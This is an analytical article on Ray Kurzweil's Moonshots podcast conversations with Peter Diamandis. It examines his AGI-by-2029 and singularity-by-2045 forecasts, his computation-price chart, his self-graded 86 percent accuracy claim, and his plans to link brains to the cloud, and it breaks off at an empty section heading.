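# Ray Kurzweil on Moonshots with Peter Diamandis: AGI by 2029, the singularity by 2045 and merging with machines

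## Kurzweil, Diamandis and their recorded conversations

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor, author and AI researcher at Google, best known for two forecasts. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match any person at any intellectual task, by 2029. He expects the singularity, when people who have merged with AI become about a million times more intelligent, in 2045. He published the first date in 1999 and the second in 2005, and has defended both on *Moonshots*, Peter Diamandis's podcast. Diamandis is an entrepreneur with a medical degree who founded XPRIZE, a foundation that runs prize competitions for technical feats.

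Kurzweil was an inventor long before he was a forecaster. Diamandis recounts in *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, a 2026 issue of his newsletter Metatrends, that Kurzweil had a computer composing music when he was 17. Kurzweil graduated from MIT in 1970, and at 26 he invented software that could read print in any typeface, which he built into a reading machine for blind people. MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* covers a lecture he gave at the university when he accepted an alumni award.

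Kurzweil took up forecasting to plan his own projects. Speech recognition needs more computation than character recognition, so he worked on characters in the 1970s and left speech for the 1980s. He began tracking how fast computers were improving to get such timing right. He tells this story in a talk in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), a collection of machine-made transcripts from the website LifeArchitect.

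Diamandis read Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* on a trek in Chile, before they had met. He knew of nowhere that taught all of its subjects together, and at the end of the book he wrote the name of a school that would. Kurzweil agreed to the plan over lunch. According to The Feedback Loop, the school's own podcast, they started Singularity University in 2008, with Kurzweil as chancellor and Diamandis as chairman. Abundance360, a membership programme with an annual summit, came later.

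Diamandis also helped bring about Kurzweil's move to Google, and likes to say that he got Kurzweil his first job. After Kurzweil wrote *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Diamandis joined the board of his start-up, Patterns, and took him to see Google's co-founder Larry Page, who sat on the XPRIZE board. Kurzweil asked for an investment, but Page offered to buy the company instead, though it was two weeks old.

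### The episodes

Kurzweil's main appearances on the show span a little over three years.

| Episode | Date | Setting | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| EP 83 | Recorded March 2023, released early 2024 | Talk and audience questions at the Abundance360 Summit in Los Angeles | Language models, the growth of computation, simulated biology, jobs |
| EP 95 | 11 April 2024 | Debate with Geoffrey Hinton at the 2024 summit | Whether AI will become sentient and should have rights |
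| EP 96 | 18 April 2024 | Panel at the same summit with Emad Mostaque, Mo Gawdat and Tristan Harris | Who will control AI, and how it will merge with people |
| EP 125 | October 2024 | Interview with Diamandis alone | The two dates, jobs, merging with AI, longevity |
| EP 223 | January 2026 | Conversation with Diamandis and the co-hosts | The definition of AGI, the singularity, consciousness |
| EP 261 | Recorded 4 May 2026, released 3 June 2026 | Conversation with the hosts and the author Steven Kotler | Why AGI is close but not yet here |

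The two episodes from April 2024 include guests with a different outlook. In Moonshots' *Ray Kurzweil & Geoff Hinton Debate the Future of AI* (2024), Kurzweil debates Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who won a Nobel Prize later that year. Moonshots' *AI Panel Discussion* (2024) features Harris, who founded the Center for Humane Technology. Each episode lasts about half an hour. Kurzweil is not a guest in the two episodes directly after EP 261 in the Moonshots (2026) list, nor in those released between 29 August and 17 September 2026.

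### A conversation between partners

Diamandis calls Kurzweil his mentor, on the show and in the newsletter, and the two have built businesses together. Half of the six recordings come from the summit of a programme they started. Diamandis also uses the show to promote his businesses. The notes to EP 261 list three under "My companies": a fund he runs with his co-host Dave Blundin, the software firm Blitzy and the health company Fountain Life (Moonshots, 2026). The advertisement for Fountain Life offers to "add healthy decades to your life". Kurzweil tells listeners that if they look after their health until the early 2030s, they can reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which a year of medical progress adds at least a year to their remaining life expectancy. This gives listeners who believe him a reason to buy a Fountain Life membership.

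Diamandis offered 100 seats at a five-hour session with Kurzweil at MIT on 4 May 2026, each in return for buying 100 copies of *We Are As Gods*, which Diamandis wrote with Kotler. A full room would have meant 10,000 copies sold, and the aim, according to Metatrends, was a place on the *New York Times* bestseller list. EP 261 almost certainly comes from that day, because the date is the same and Kotler and the co-hosts were billed to appear in both, although the episode's notes do not mention MIT. The episode is probably a selection from the session, since it runs for 94 minutes and Diamandis had promised his guests a confidential discussion.

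The hosts do press Kurzweil, though mostly on whether change will come sooner and faster than he predicts. In EP 125, Diamandis asked why the singularity should take until 2045 if AI reaches the human level in 2029 and keeps doubling. He also asked whether AI that improves itself would cause a sudden intelligence explosion. Kurzweil said no, because the rise will be exponential, though it will still seem very fast. Diamandis asked twice about the 20 percent chance of a bad outcome that he attributed to Hinton and Elon Musk, but Kurzweil gave no number. The co-host Alexander Wissner-Gross, a computer scientist, went further in January 2026. He responded to Kurzweil's view that no scientific test can settle whether something is conscious by proposing ways to measure self-awareness in language models.

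The hosts rarely ask why 2029 might be too early, or check a fact. In EP 83 Kurzweil told the audience that Britain used the Colossus computer to win the Battle of Britain. Colossus began work in 1944, more than three years after that battle, but the conversation continued without a correction. The episodes are therefore good evidence of what Kurzweil thinks, but rather weak evidence that he is right. Even as a record of his views they need some care, because the transcripts in *Ray Kurzweil* sometimes attribute one man's words to the other. In EP 125, "Ray" recalls joining "your board at that company", which only Diamandis could have said.

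### The book behind the conversations

Kurzweil makes his full argument in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), which updates the case he made in 2005. Diamandis, in a blurb for the cover, calls him "the greatest oracle of our digital age". Chapter 1 divides the history of the universe into six stages of information processing: physics and chemistry, life, brains, human technology, the merger of people with machines, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. Kurzweil places humanity in the fourth. Chapter 2 covers how people are reinventing intelligence and how the singularity will come about. Chapter 3, "Who Am I?", is about consciousness and personal identity, and chapter 4 argues from long-run statistics that life is getting exponentially better. Chapter 5 deals with jobs. Chapter 6 covers the next thirty years of medicine, first the defeat of ageing and then the enhancement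 of the brain. Chapter 7, "Peril", is about the dangers of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, and the book closes with a six-page dialogue with Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth whom nobody believed. The chapter on how life is improving takes up 84 pages and the one on peril takes up 20, which suggests how optimistic Kurzweil is.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his predictions on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He considers Moore's law, the observation that engineers keep fitting smaller transistors onto chips, only one instance of this law.

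Kurzweil's main exhibit is a chart of the price-performance of computation, the number of calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Each point represents the best machine of its time, and each step up the vertical axis is ten times the one below, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The chart starts in 1939 with a machine that the German engineer Konrad Zuse built from relays, the electromechanical switches used in telephone exchanges. It continues through vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits to Nvidia's B200 chip in 2024. By Kurzweil's count in EP 83, only 10 of the 80 best machines had anything to do with Intel, the company most people associate with Moore's law.

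In EP 125, Kurzweil put the total gain at 75 quadrillion-fold, or 7.5 × 10¹⁶. Since 2⁵⁶ is about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, that is about 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every 18 months. He gives a faster pace in the book, a doubling about every 16 months. That fits his figure that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was writing as it had in 2005, which is 13.5 doublings in roughly 18 years. By his numbers, growth has sped up a little.

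The starting value Kurzweil appears to give in EP 125 does not match the increase he claims. He puts the B200 at half a trillion calculations per second per dollar and Zuse's machine at 0.00007, a ratio of only about 7 quadrillion. The transcript of EP 83 has both 0.00007 and 0.000007, and the smaller number yields 71 quadrillion, close to his claim. The chart in the book also supports the smaller number, because its axis continues below 0.00001, which only that value would require. Most likely a zero was lost in speech or transcription. The machine transcript of a talk Kurzweil gave in Barcelona in 2025 has a larger error, listing the Nvidia chip at 0.00005, which would make it slower than Zuse's relay machine.

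The figures at the other end of the line are also hard to reconcile. In March 2023 Kurzweil gave the current value as 50 billion calculations per second per dollar, but his figure for 2024 was ten times that, while the trend would have produced about a doubling. The earlier figure may already have been out of date, or the newer one may include low-precision arithmetic, which gives AI chips much of their speed. Neither problem changes the trend much, because a factor of ten is only 3.3 doublings. With the less favourable reading at both ends, the doubling time is about 20 months instead of 18.

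A bigger worry is that this trend is easily confused with faster ones. A doubling every 18 months is growth of about 59 percent a year. In EP 125, Diamandis quoted Musk as seeing a hundredfold gain each year from computation and better algorithms combined. Kurzweil replied that this was about right for large language models, then compared them with those of two years earlier. Cheaper computation can explain only a small part of that gain. The rest must come from better software, which Kurzweil mentions, and from companies spending more.

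How good is the evidence for the law itself? For the trend, fairly good. Kurzweil says that he first drew the chart some 40 years before EP 83, when half of the line existed, and that the second half has gone where he projected it. That is a forecast that came true over four decades, which counts for much more than a curve fitted afterwards. He also points out that nobody knew about the trend during its first 40 years, so no one can have been steering towards it. (Chip companies did later plan around Moore's law, so this argument only covers the early part.)

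The explanation is weaker. Vacuum tubes came out of radio and telephony, and relay computers did nothing to help engineers invent them. The doubling time would also be steady if better tools were only just keeping up with harder problems, and a slowdown would then be less surprising. Diamandis asked Kurzweil in EP 125 whether he expected a slowdown, and he said no. In the book, Kurzweil accepts that transistors will reach their physical limits and expects some new technology to take over, as has happened before. The chart contains only three such changes, from relays to tubes, from tubes to transistors and from transistors to integrated circuits, which is not many to generalise from. This may not matter much for 2029, since the long-run pace requires only about three doublings between 2024 and then, compared with fourteen between 2024 and 2045.

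## AGI by 2029: the definition, the argument and the record

Kurzweil has kept his 2029 date since 1999, but he now expects AI to do more by then. In EP 83, recorded in March 2023, he expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In EP 125, a year and a half later, he expected AI to equal or beat the best human at every task people do. The transcripts of both episodes are in *Ray Kurzweil*. In January 2026 he raised the standard again, to expert-level performance in thousands of fields plus the ability to combine insights across all of them, according to Ray Data Co's summary of EP 223.

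A date that was right for Kurzweil's first definition of AGI, passing the Turing test, would be surprisingly early for the third, expertise in thousands of fields. His Turing test was always a hard one. He treats passing it as equivalent to matching people in general, which is the second definition, and says a computer would have to play dumb to pass, because knowing too much would give it away. In practice the first two definitions have differed. He agreed in EP 125 that people were already saying GPT-4 could pass, and nobody thinks GPT-4 could do everything a human can. The third definition is more demanding still, since no person is an expert in thousands of fields.

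Kurzweil gets round this by predicting three or four years of argument, in which claims that AGI has arrived pile up, before the dispute ends in 2029. "By 2029, I think everyone will accept it," he says in a passage of EP 223 quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*. His forecast is therefore about opinion as well as machines, and it will be awkward to score because a few stubborn sceptics would be enough to falsify it. He deserves some credit for making the target harder when he could have declared victory, but he can still fall back on the looser definitions if the prediction fails.

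Alexander Wissner-Gross, the co-host, argues in Metatrends' *Tracking the Singularity* (June 2026) that "some form" of AGI has existed since 2020, when large language models became able to pick up a new task from a few examples. He thinks generality was what mattered, and that in a few decades nobody will care whether AGI came in 2020 or 2029. He has a point about breadth, since the models of 2020 would attempt almost anything, but they did most of it badly. Kurzweil's stricter definition is more useful because most of what people want to know about AGI, such as whether it can replace an expert, depends on how well it does things.

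### The argument from computation

In June 2024, the American radio programme Science Friday asked Kurzweil why he had been right about AGI when other experts were wrong. He replied, "Because I have a graph" (*'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, 2024).

The experts are those who attended a conference that Kurzweil says Stanford held in response to his forecast. He tells this story nearly every time he defends the date. The main points stay the same: the experts agreed that human-level AI would come but expected it to take a hundred years, and he alone said thirty. The details vary. He puts the audience at several hundred in EP 125 and about a thousand on Science Friday. In EP 125, he says 80 percent of the experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, expected it to take a hundred years. In the Barcelona talk of 2025, 80 percent is the share who thought AGI would happen at all,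 and on Science Friday he says everybody thought so. He never cites a published tally in these accounts. The story is decent evidence that 2029 was an unusual forecast at the time, which hardly anyone disputes, but it has no bearing on whether the forecast was well founded.

That depends on the graph, the chart of how many calculations a dollar buys. Written out, the argument has three premises:

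1. The amount of computation that a dollar buys will keep growing exponentially.
2. Enough computation, with better software, produces human-level ability.
3. The curve reaches the necessary level by 2029.

Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in cosmology, disputes the first premise in StarTalk's *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*. He says the one law of nature about exponential trends is that they end. Chip companies chose to keep Moore's law going and had to spend more and more on each doubling. Moore's law is now over, he says, because a transistor cannot be smaller than an atom, and computers now gain power by getting bigger or stacking chips.

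Kurzweil's answer, given in *The Singularity is Nearer*, is that when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over. He had already named the three-dimensional chip as the successor to Moore's law in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), so he had predicted the stacking that Becker takes as a sign of the end. He calculated that computing would not reach its physical limits until late this century. The disagreement hardly affects the 2029 prediction, because so few doublings remain before then.

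A more damaging objection concerns the shape of the curve. In 2010 Kurzweil described the growth as "doubly exponential", meaning that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, which would make the line on his chart bend upwards. He now calls the line absolutely straight, which is ordinary exponential growth. The software engineer Dan Luu argues that Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and ignored the mechanism. Luu recalls that when Kurzweil was writing, chip engineers expected the extra speed-up to be temporary and smaller transistors to stop bringing the usual performance gains. This was so widely known that it came up in undergraduate classes.

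In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil forecast that by 2019 a machine costing about $6,000 in today's money would do 20 million billion calculations a second. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compared this with an Apple iMac Pro and found that the computer was about a thousand times too slow, even at a price above $10,000. A graphics processor would have been a fairer choice, but the forecast was also far too high by Kurzweil's own figures. At the 50 billion calculations per dollar that he quoted in March 2023, $6,000 bought about a sixty-seventh of what he had forecast for 2019.

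### From computation to a mind

Becker also objects to the second premise, saying that intelligence is not a single number that a computer can turn up. Kurzweil's best reply is that language models improved as they grew. In EP 83 he recalled that models with 100 million connections did very little, that they began to work at around 10 billion, and that the newest had 100 billion and were heading for a trillion. He also mentioned a critic's claim that language models could not solve math problems posed in words, which was out of date within a year.

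This is real evidence that scale improves ability, and it has become much stronger since 2023, but it doesn't show that scale improves every ability at the same rate. In the same session, Kurzweil conceded that AI could do fantastic things with language but could not clear a table and wash the dishes, which is roughly what one would expect if Becker is right about intelligence. Kurzweil's own definition of AGI, which covers thousands of separate fields, also fits Becker's view better than it fits an argument based on one number.

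The third premise needs that number. In EP 261 Kurzweil put the brain at 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, each performing about 200 calculations a second. Multiplied out:

10¹⁴ synapses × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

That much hardware costs $40,000 at his 2024 figure of half a trillion calculations per second per dollar. It would cost about $4,000 by 2029 if the calculations per second that a dollar buys doubled every 18 months.

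The sum leaves out most of what makes a brain useful. It treats one signal at one synapse as one calculation, but a signal could be equivalent to many calculations, or to less than one if much of the brain's activity is redundant. It ignores memory and the speed at which data moves between memory and processor, which often limits real AI systems. It covers running a mind but not training one, though a person needs decades of learning to become an expert, and AI companies need enormous amounts of computation for the equivalent. It also takes for granted the software that a $40,000 machine would need to do what a brain does.

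Even if the estimate is correct, it does not imply a date of 2029. An AI company can easily afford $40,000 of hardware, and could easily have afforded the $400,000 that the same hardware would have cost at the price Kurzweil gave in March 2023. If computation were the bottleneck, the large laboratories would have had human-level AI before he recorded EP 125. The argument supports a later date only if the hardware must be cheap enough for some particular buyer, and Kurzweil does not identify that buyer in his argument.

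On Science Friday, Kurzweil gave a threshold of about a trillion calculations a second. Taken literally, this is 20,000 times lower than the estimate in EP 261, a difference of 14 doublings, or about 21 years on his curve. He may have meant a trillion *per dollar*. He had just put the latest chip at 135 billion, presumably per dollar, and a trillion is about three doublings above that, which he would reach close to 2029 on his curve. On that reading, enough computing power to match EP 261's estimate for the brain would cost $20,000, but he doesn't explain why AGI should arrive at that price rather than one ten times higher or lower.

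The figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ is also the 20 million billion that he forecast for 2019. The 1999 book therefore predicted cheap brain-scale hardware ten years before AI passed the Turing test. By his current numbers, $6,000 will buy that hardware in about 2028, nine years late. If AGI does come by 2029, it will have come through companies spending vastly more than the price of a personal computer and software improving faster than his original schedule required. Kurzweil would still have been right about the date, which would be impressive, but the graph would not be the reason he was right.

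### The 86 percent claim

If the argument does not establish the date, Kurzweil's forecasting record may still be some evidence for it. Diamandis said in EP 125 that Kurzweil's predictions are about 86 percent accurate, allowing a year or two either way, and put the figure in the title of the newsletter issue advertising the MIT session.

The 86 percent figure comes from Kurzweil's own grading, in his 2010 essay, of 147 predictions that *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups add up to 127, or 86 percent. He used "essentially correct" for predictions that had not come true by the end of 2009 but were only a few years away from doing so. He thought this was fair because the book made its predictions by decade.

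Kurzweil graded his predictions generously. The book said that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore iPods as pins. It also said that most portable computers would have no keyboard, which he justified by counting cameras and music players as computers. The book said three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used", and he wrote that the technology was not yet common in all chips but that the prediction was not false. Other judgements were reasonable, such as the one on telephone translation, which did not exist as a product in early 2009 but was available in popular apps by December.

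An earlier self-assessment divided the same book into 108 predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* lists 89 of those as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, or 94 percent in total. The magazine called scoring him a "difficult and contentious exercise", and even the number of predictions differs from one count to another.

Outsiders have given much lower scores. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their ratings, 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. In a second group, recruited through a volunteering site, the figures were 30 percent and 57 percent. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". He later repeated the exercise for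 the same book's 2019 forecasts, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. About a quarter of the ratings were true or weakly true, and half were outright false. Every volunteer rejected the same five statements, all about virtual reality or lifelike remote presence.

Luu's figure is lower still. He checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited in support of the 86 percent and scored it at 7 percent. The gap is partly due to method. Many of Kurzweil's predictions combine several claims, so a marker who requires every part to be right will fail most of them, while one who marks each claim separately will pass many. Hinesight's *More on Technological Forecasting Accuracy*, by a fellow forecaster, calls Kurzweil's marking "essentially sound" apart from a few quibbles. But that forecaster had also marked his own forecasts and rated 88 percent of them correct or essentially correct, close to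 the 86 percent Kurzweil gave himself.

Armstrong's numbers look like the best guide, because he used several assessors and published his method. For specific claims about a distant decade, 30 to 40 percent accuracy is far better than guessing would produce. But his numbers don't support the podcast's use of the 86 percent figure. That was Kurzweil's score for his own ten-year forecasts for a single year, and it is now used as a general accuracy rate. TWiT's *Beyond AGI* quotes him as now saying that 86 percent were right "within one year", though his own essay had allowed a few years. Summaries of EP 223 credit the number to Wikipedia and apply it to thirty years of predictions.

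The pattern of Kurzweil's mistakes is probably more informative than any overall score. One reader of Armstrong's results noted that he overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software, and that several of his software forecasts for 2019, such as live captioning and everyday machine translation, came true only just in time. This pattern supports his AGI forecast, which is mostly about software, but not his longevity forecasts, which are about biology.

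### Dates that moved

The AGI date has not moved in 27 years, but some of the dates around it have. The clearest case is longevity escape velocity.

| When Kurzweil spoke | When he expected it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Within ten years | Luu |
| 2016 | By 2029 | Luu |
| March 2023 (EP 83) | By the end of the decade | *Ray Kurzweil* |
| June 2024 | Between 2029 and 2035 | Science Friday |
| October 2024 (EP 125) | Around 2032 | *Ray Kurzweil* |
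| January 2026 (EP 223) | By 2032 | TeamDay |

Between 2001 and 2016 the predicted date moved 18 years later, so it was further away in 2016 than it had been in 2001. It slipped another two or three years between EP 83 and EP 125, and has been steady since. In EP 125, neither host nor guest mentioned the change. Diamandis praised Kurzweil for being very specific about this prediction, and gave the date as the end of 2030 a moment after Kurzweil had said 2032.

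Kurzweil's forecast for household robots may have moved later too. In March 2023 he expected capable humanoid robots to be "quite prevalent within a few years". TeamDay reports him saying in January 2026 that robots would manage the dishes and the cleaning by 2026 or 2027, and in EP 261, four months later, his date was 2029. TeamDay's account is a machine-written summary, so that date is less reliable than the other two. Kurzweil could also consistently expect a working robot in 2027 and one that households can afford in 2029.

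### How 2029 looks in December 2026

In EP 261, recorded in May 2026, Kurzweil said AI still lacked two things needed for AGI, an understanding of physics and affordable robots. Affordable robots are an odd requirement for a definition based on expertise in thousands of fields. They fit better with the older standard of doing anything that any human can do, which would make the 2029 prediction depend on manufacturing and prices as well as on intelligence.

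Kurzweil's date no longer looks extreme. By June 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also arrived at 2029, according to Metatrends. Hassabis proposed a demanding test: give a model only what people knew up to 1901 and see whether it can work out special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. No system could do it then. Elon Musk has predicted earlier dates than Kurzweil. In October 2024 Diamandis reported that Musk expected AGI in 2025, and by January 2026 Musk's date was 2026, according to Kurzweil. Kurzweil replied that 2026 would bring many things that resemble AGI but would not convince people. With less than a month of the year left, he seems to have been right.

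Other forecasters are far more cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports an April and May poll of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. The institute asked them when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. This milestone is easier than Kurzweil's in one way, because it needs no robots, and perhaps harder in another, because falling short in a single occupation would delay it. Still, the medians are 21 and 18 years later than Kurzweil's date, and the different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap.

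The panel answered about six months before AI helped to settle the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, on 20 November. He found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). So in this one field, three years before Kurzweil's deadline, AI has done what no expert managed in 167 years, though with an expert guiding the approach. That makes 2029 more believable than it was when the panel answered, but how much more depends on how far the success carries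 over to other fields. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check an answer at once and at almost no cost, which allows a system to try again and again. Medicine and law have no comparable check, and a robot that learns to wash dishes by trial and error will break some of them.

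## The singularity by 2045: merging human and machine intelligence

Diamandis asked Kurzweil in EP 125, and again in EP 223, why the singularity should take another 16 years if AI matches the best human experts in 2029 and keeps improving exponentially. In EP 125, which *Ray Kurzweil* transcribes, he counted about ten doublings still to come and doubted that anyone could predict anything as far ahead as 2035.

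Kurzweil uses "the singularity" to mean the point at which people have merged with AI and can do for themselves everything that it can do. He expects AI to go well beyond human ability in the 2030s, but he doesn't count that as the singularity while AI remains separate from the people who consult it.

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function is undefined, and from physics, where the known laws break down at the centre of a black hole. Kurzweil writes that he uses it only as a metaphor, because people with today's intelligence cannot comprehend what lies beyond the singularity. He does not mean that anything becomes infinite. He adds that people will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt, so the singularity might not seem especially baffling to those living through it.

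Diamandis describes a different event. In Metatrends he credits Kurzweil with predicting that by 2045 AI will surpass all human intelligence combined and begin to improve itself, each version building a better one. Kurzweil's book has the self-improvement come first, in the 2030s. If AI surpasses humanity by 2045 without people merging with it, only Diamandis's version of the singularity will have occurred. According to Ray Data Co's *Ray Kurzweil & Geoff Hinton Debate the Future of AI* (2024), a machine-written summary of EP 95, Hinton gave even odds of superintelligence within 5 to 20 years and worried that AI would have no incentive to merge with people.

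### No hard takeoff

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-foom debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) argue about a "hard takeoff", a jump to superintelligence so rapid that the AI directs its own further improvement. They disagree about how fast this could happen and whether a single AI could do it alone. Kurzweil accepts that AI will improve itself, but he told Diamandis that he expects an exponential rise instead of a sudden jump. In EP 125, he described the opposing view, in which AI gets established and then, "boom", the singularity follows in a fraction of a second.

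The only reason Kurzweil gave on the show for expecting a smooth rise was the long-run trend, which may be a poor guide here because human engineers produced it. He forecasts that from 2029 companies will be able to run many copies of an AI that is expert in thousands of fields, presumably including chip design and AI research. Under his law of accelerating returns, better tools speed up the making of the next ones, so the biggest improvement in tools so far would probably make progress faster than the trend.

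The best answer is probably that chip factories take years to build and experiments take time, however clever the designer. But this argument applies more to hardware than to software, which needs no new factory. It seems plausible that the price of computation will fall steadily after 2029, but much less certain that AI's abilities will rise steadily, and Kurzweil's confidence that they will is hard to justify.

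The smooth path also makes 2045 seem somewhat arbitrary, because an exponential curve has no special point. The date depends on how much more intelligent people must become before Kurzweil calls the change the singularity.

### A thousandfold or a millionfold

Kurzweil usually predicts that people will multiply their intelligence a millionfold or more. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2022 that the increase would be "many millions fold" by 2045, and he gave a millionfold in EP 125 and in Barcelona. In EP 223, in the exchange that Moonshots reproduces, he said "a thousand times greater". This was probably not a transcription error, since the episode's title, as given in Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, includes "Intelligence 1000x". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him promising a billionfold increase, which is a million times the figure in EP 223.

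He doesn't derive any of them on the show, but his growth rate for computation allows a rough check:

16 years ÷ 1.5 years per doubling ≈ 10.7 doublings ≈ a 1,600-fold gain

If one dollar's worth of hardware improves at the usual pace from 2029, cheaper computation alone yields a factor of about 1,600, roughly the thousandfold increase in EP 223. A millionfold increase needs a further factor of about 600 from better software. That fits Kurzweil's claim in EP 125 that software had made the same progress as hardware, since two factors of 1,600 multiply to about 2.6 million. A billionfold increase would need a factor of about 600,000 from software, more than equal progress would supply.

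By the same numbers, Kurzweil's promise of a millionfold gain depends heavily on software. At his estimate of the brain's computing power, hardware to match one brain would cost about $4,000 in 2029 and $2.50 in 2045. Matching a thousand brains in 2045 would then cost $2,500 per person, about as much as a good laptop, and matching a million would cost $2.5 million per person, not counting electricity. In EP 83 Kurzweil said the millionfold gain would be "true of everybody", but without the software gains only the very rich could afford it.

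The unit is also a problem. In the book Kurzweil defines the singularity by computing power, millions of times what biology provides, but on the show he usually talks about intelligence. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), he defined intelligence as using limited resources to solve problems, with more of it meaning faster solutions and harder problems. A thousand times the computation could make someone faster, but it's much less clear what it would mean for their problems to be a thousand times harder. Hinton pointed out in EP 95 that language models have about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet hold comparable knowledge. If a hundredfold difference in size can matter so little, multiples of computing power are a poor measure of multiples of intelligence.

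The thousandfold figure is also hard to reconcile with the 2045 date. Kurzweil writes that when people connect their brains to the cloud in the 2030s, the non-biological part will already provide thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. By the standard of EP 223, the singularity would then arrive perhaps a decade early. Only the millionfold figure fits both the book and 2045.

### Connecting the brain to the cloud

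The merger depends on the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles language and abstract thought. Kurzweil pictures it as a hierarchy, with simple patterns at the bottom and abstract ideas at the top. In his scheme, tiny devices would read signals from the upper levels and send them to computers in data centres. Simulated neurons there would act as extra layers of neocortex, and their output would return to the brain as if it were the person's own thought. He notes that neurons work at several hundred cycles per second and digital hardware at several billion.

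Kurzweil wants answers from the cloud to appear as immediately as memories do. Looking something up on a phone takes five or ten seconds, he said in EP 125, while a memory simply appears. Lifeboat Foundation's machine-generated summary of EP 223 dates the high-bandwidth connections this requires to the mid-2030s.

He is much vaguer about the device. In EP 125 he expected nanorobots small enough to work among brain cells to do far more than today's implants. In the 2025 interview with TWiT he said the merger would not require surgery and suggested virtual reality as one route. When the host, Leo Laporte, offered to wear a helmet, Kurzweil told him he wouldn't have to wear anything, but a minute later compared the technology to a virtual reality headset that people put on and take off. Asked when people would get an implant and how it would happen, he said he really wasn't sure.

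Virtual reality would not meet Kurzweil's own standard for merging with machines. A headset works through the eyes and ears, as a phone does, and nobody mistakes what it displays for their own thoughts. The merger needs a direct connection to the brain, so the state of brain-computer interfaces is the best evidence on whether a merger in the 2030s is realistic.

In October 2024, Kurzweil mentioned two paralysed patients who could control a computer through implants from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. Neuralink had about 20 patients with implants by the start of 2026. Its competitor Synchron, which threads its device through a vein instead of opening the skull, had implanted it in ten people by 2025. These trials are for people with severe paralysis, who gain a great deal from being able to move a cursor. The implants would yet add almost nothing for healthy people, who can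 already do this by hand.

Injectable devices are at an earlier stage. Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT reported in 2025 that it had attached microscopic electronics to living immune cells and injected them into the bloodstream of mice. The cells carried the devices to an inflamed part of the brain, where they stimulated nearby neurons. This is a step towards what Kurzweil describes because it needed no brain surgery. But the devices did not read thoughts or exchange data with a computer, and the merger requires both.

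The number of connections is a bigger obstacle. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and the human neocortex has roughly 16 billion neurons. If the number of electrodes doubled every 18 months from the first human implant in 2024, reaching one electrode per neuron would take 24 doublings, or until about 2060. Kurzweil told TWiT that a device need only detect activity where the key thoughts arise. Even if that meant one neuron in a hundred, the same pace would not provide enough electrodes until about 2050. One electrode can pick up several neurons, which would bring these dates forward, but doubling every 18 months is a generous assumption. Kurzweil's chart shows the price of computation, and a lower price does not by itself make it safe to put millions of sensors into someone's head.

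### How fast can a brain communicate?

Neuralink's first patient reached about 8 bits per second when controlling a cursor, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. That is close to the rate of all human behaviour, which the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) at about 10 bits per second, whether someone is typing or playing a video game. The senses take in around a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister suggest that a healthy person use a telephone instead of an implant, because they expect that an implant would let the person communicate with a computer no faster than about 10 bits per second.

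In EP 125, one of the two men put human communication at about 40 bits per second, and the other replied that thoughts occur much faster inside the head. (The transcript mixes up the speakers here.) Zheng and Meister disagree with that reply, because they think deliberate thought is slow too, not just speech and movement. If they are right, a wider channel out of the brain would mostly carry signals that the person never consciously uses.

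The estimate of 10 bits per second doesn't rule out enormous gains from AI. A chief executive also gives orders at that rate, and thousands of people can act on them. The estimate also doesn't limit how much computation the cloud could do between a question and its answer. But exchanging questions and answers with the cloud looks like having a brilliant assistant, and Kurzweil says the merger will end that separation between person and machine. To achieve this, engineers would have to link the cloud to the brain's fast internal signals without sending everything through the slow part, and nobody knows whether a brain could use such a link.

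### Is the result still you?

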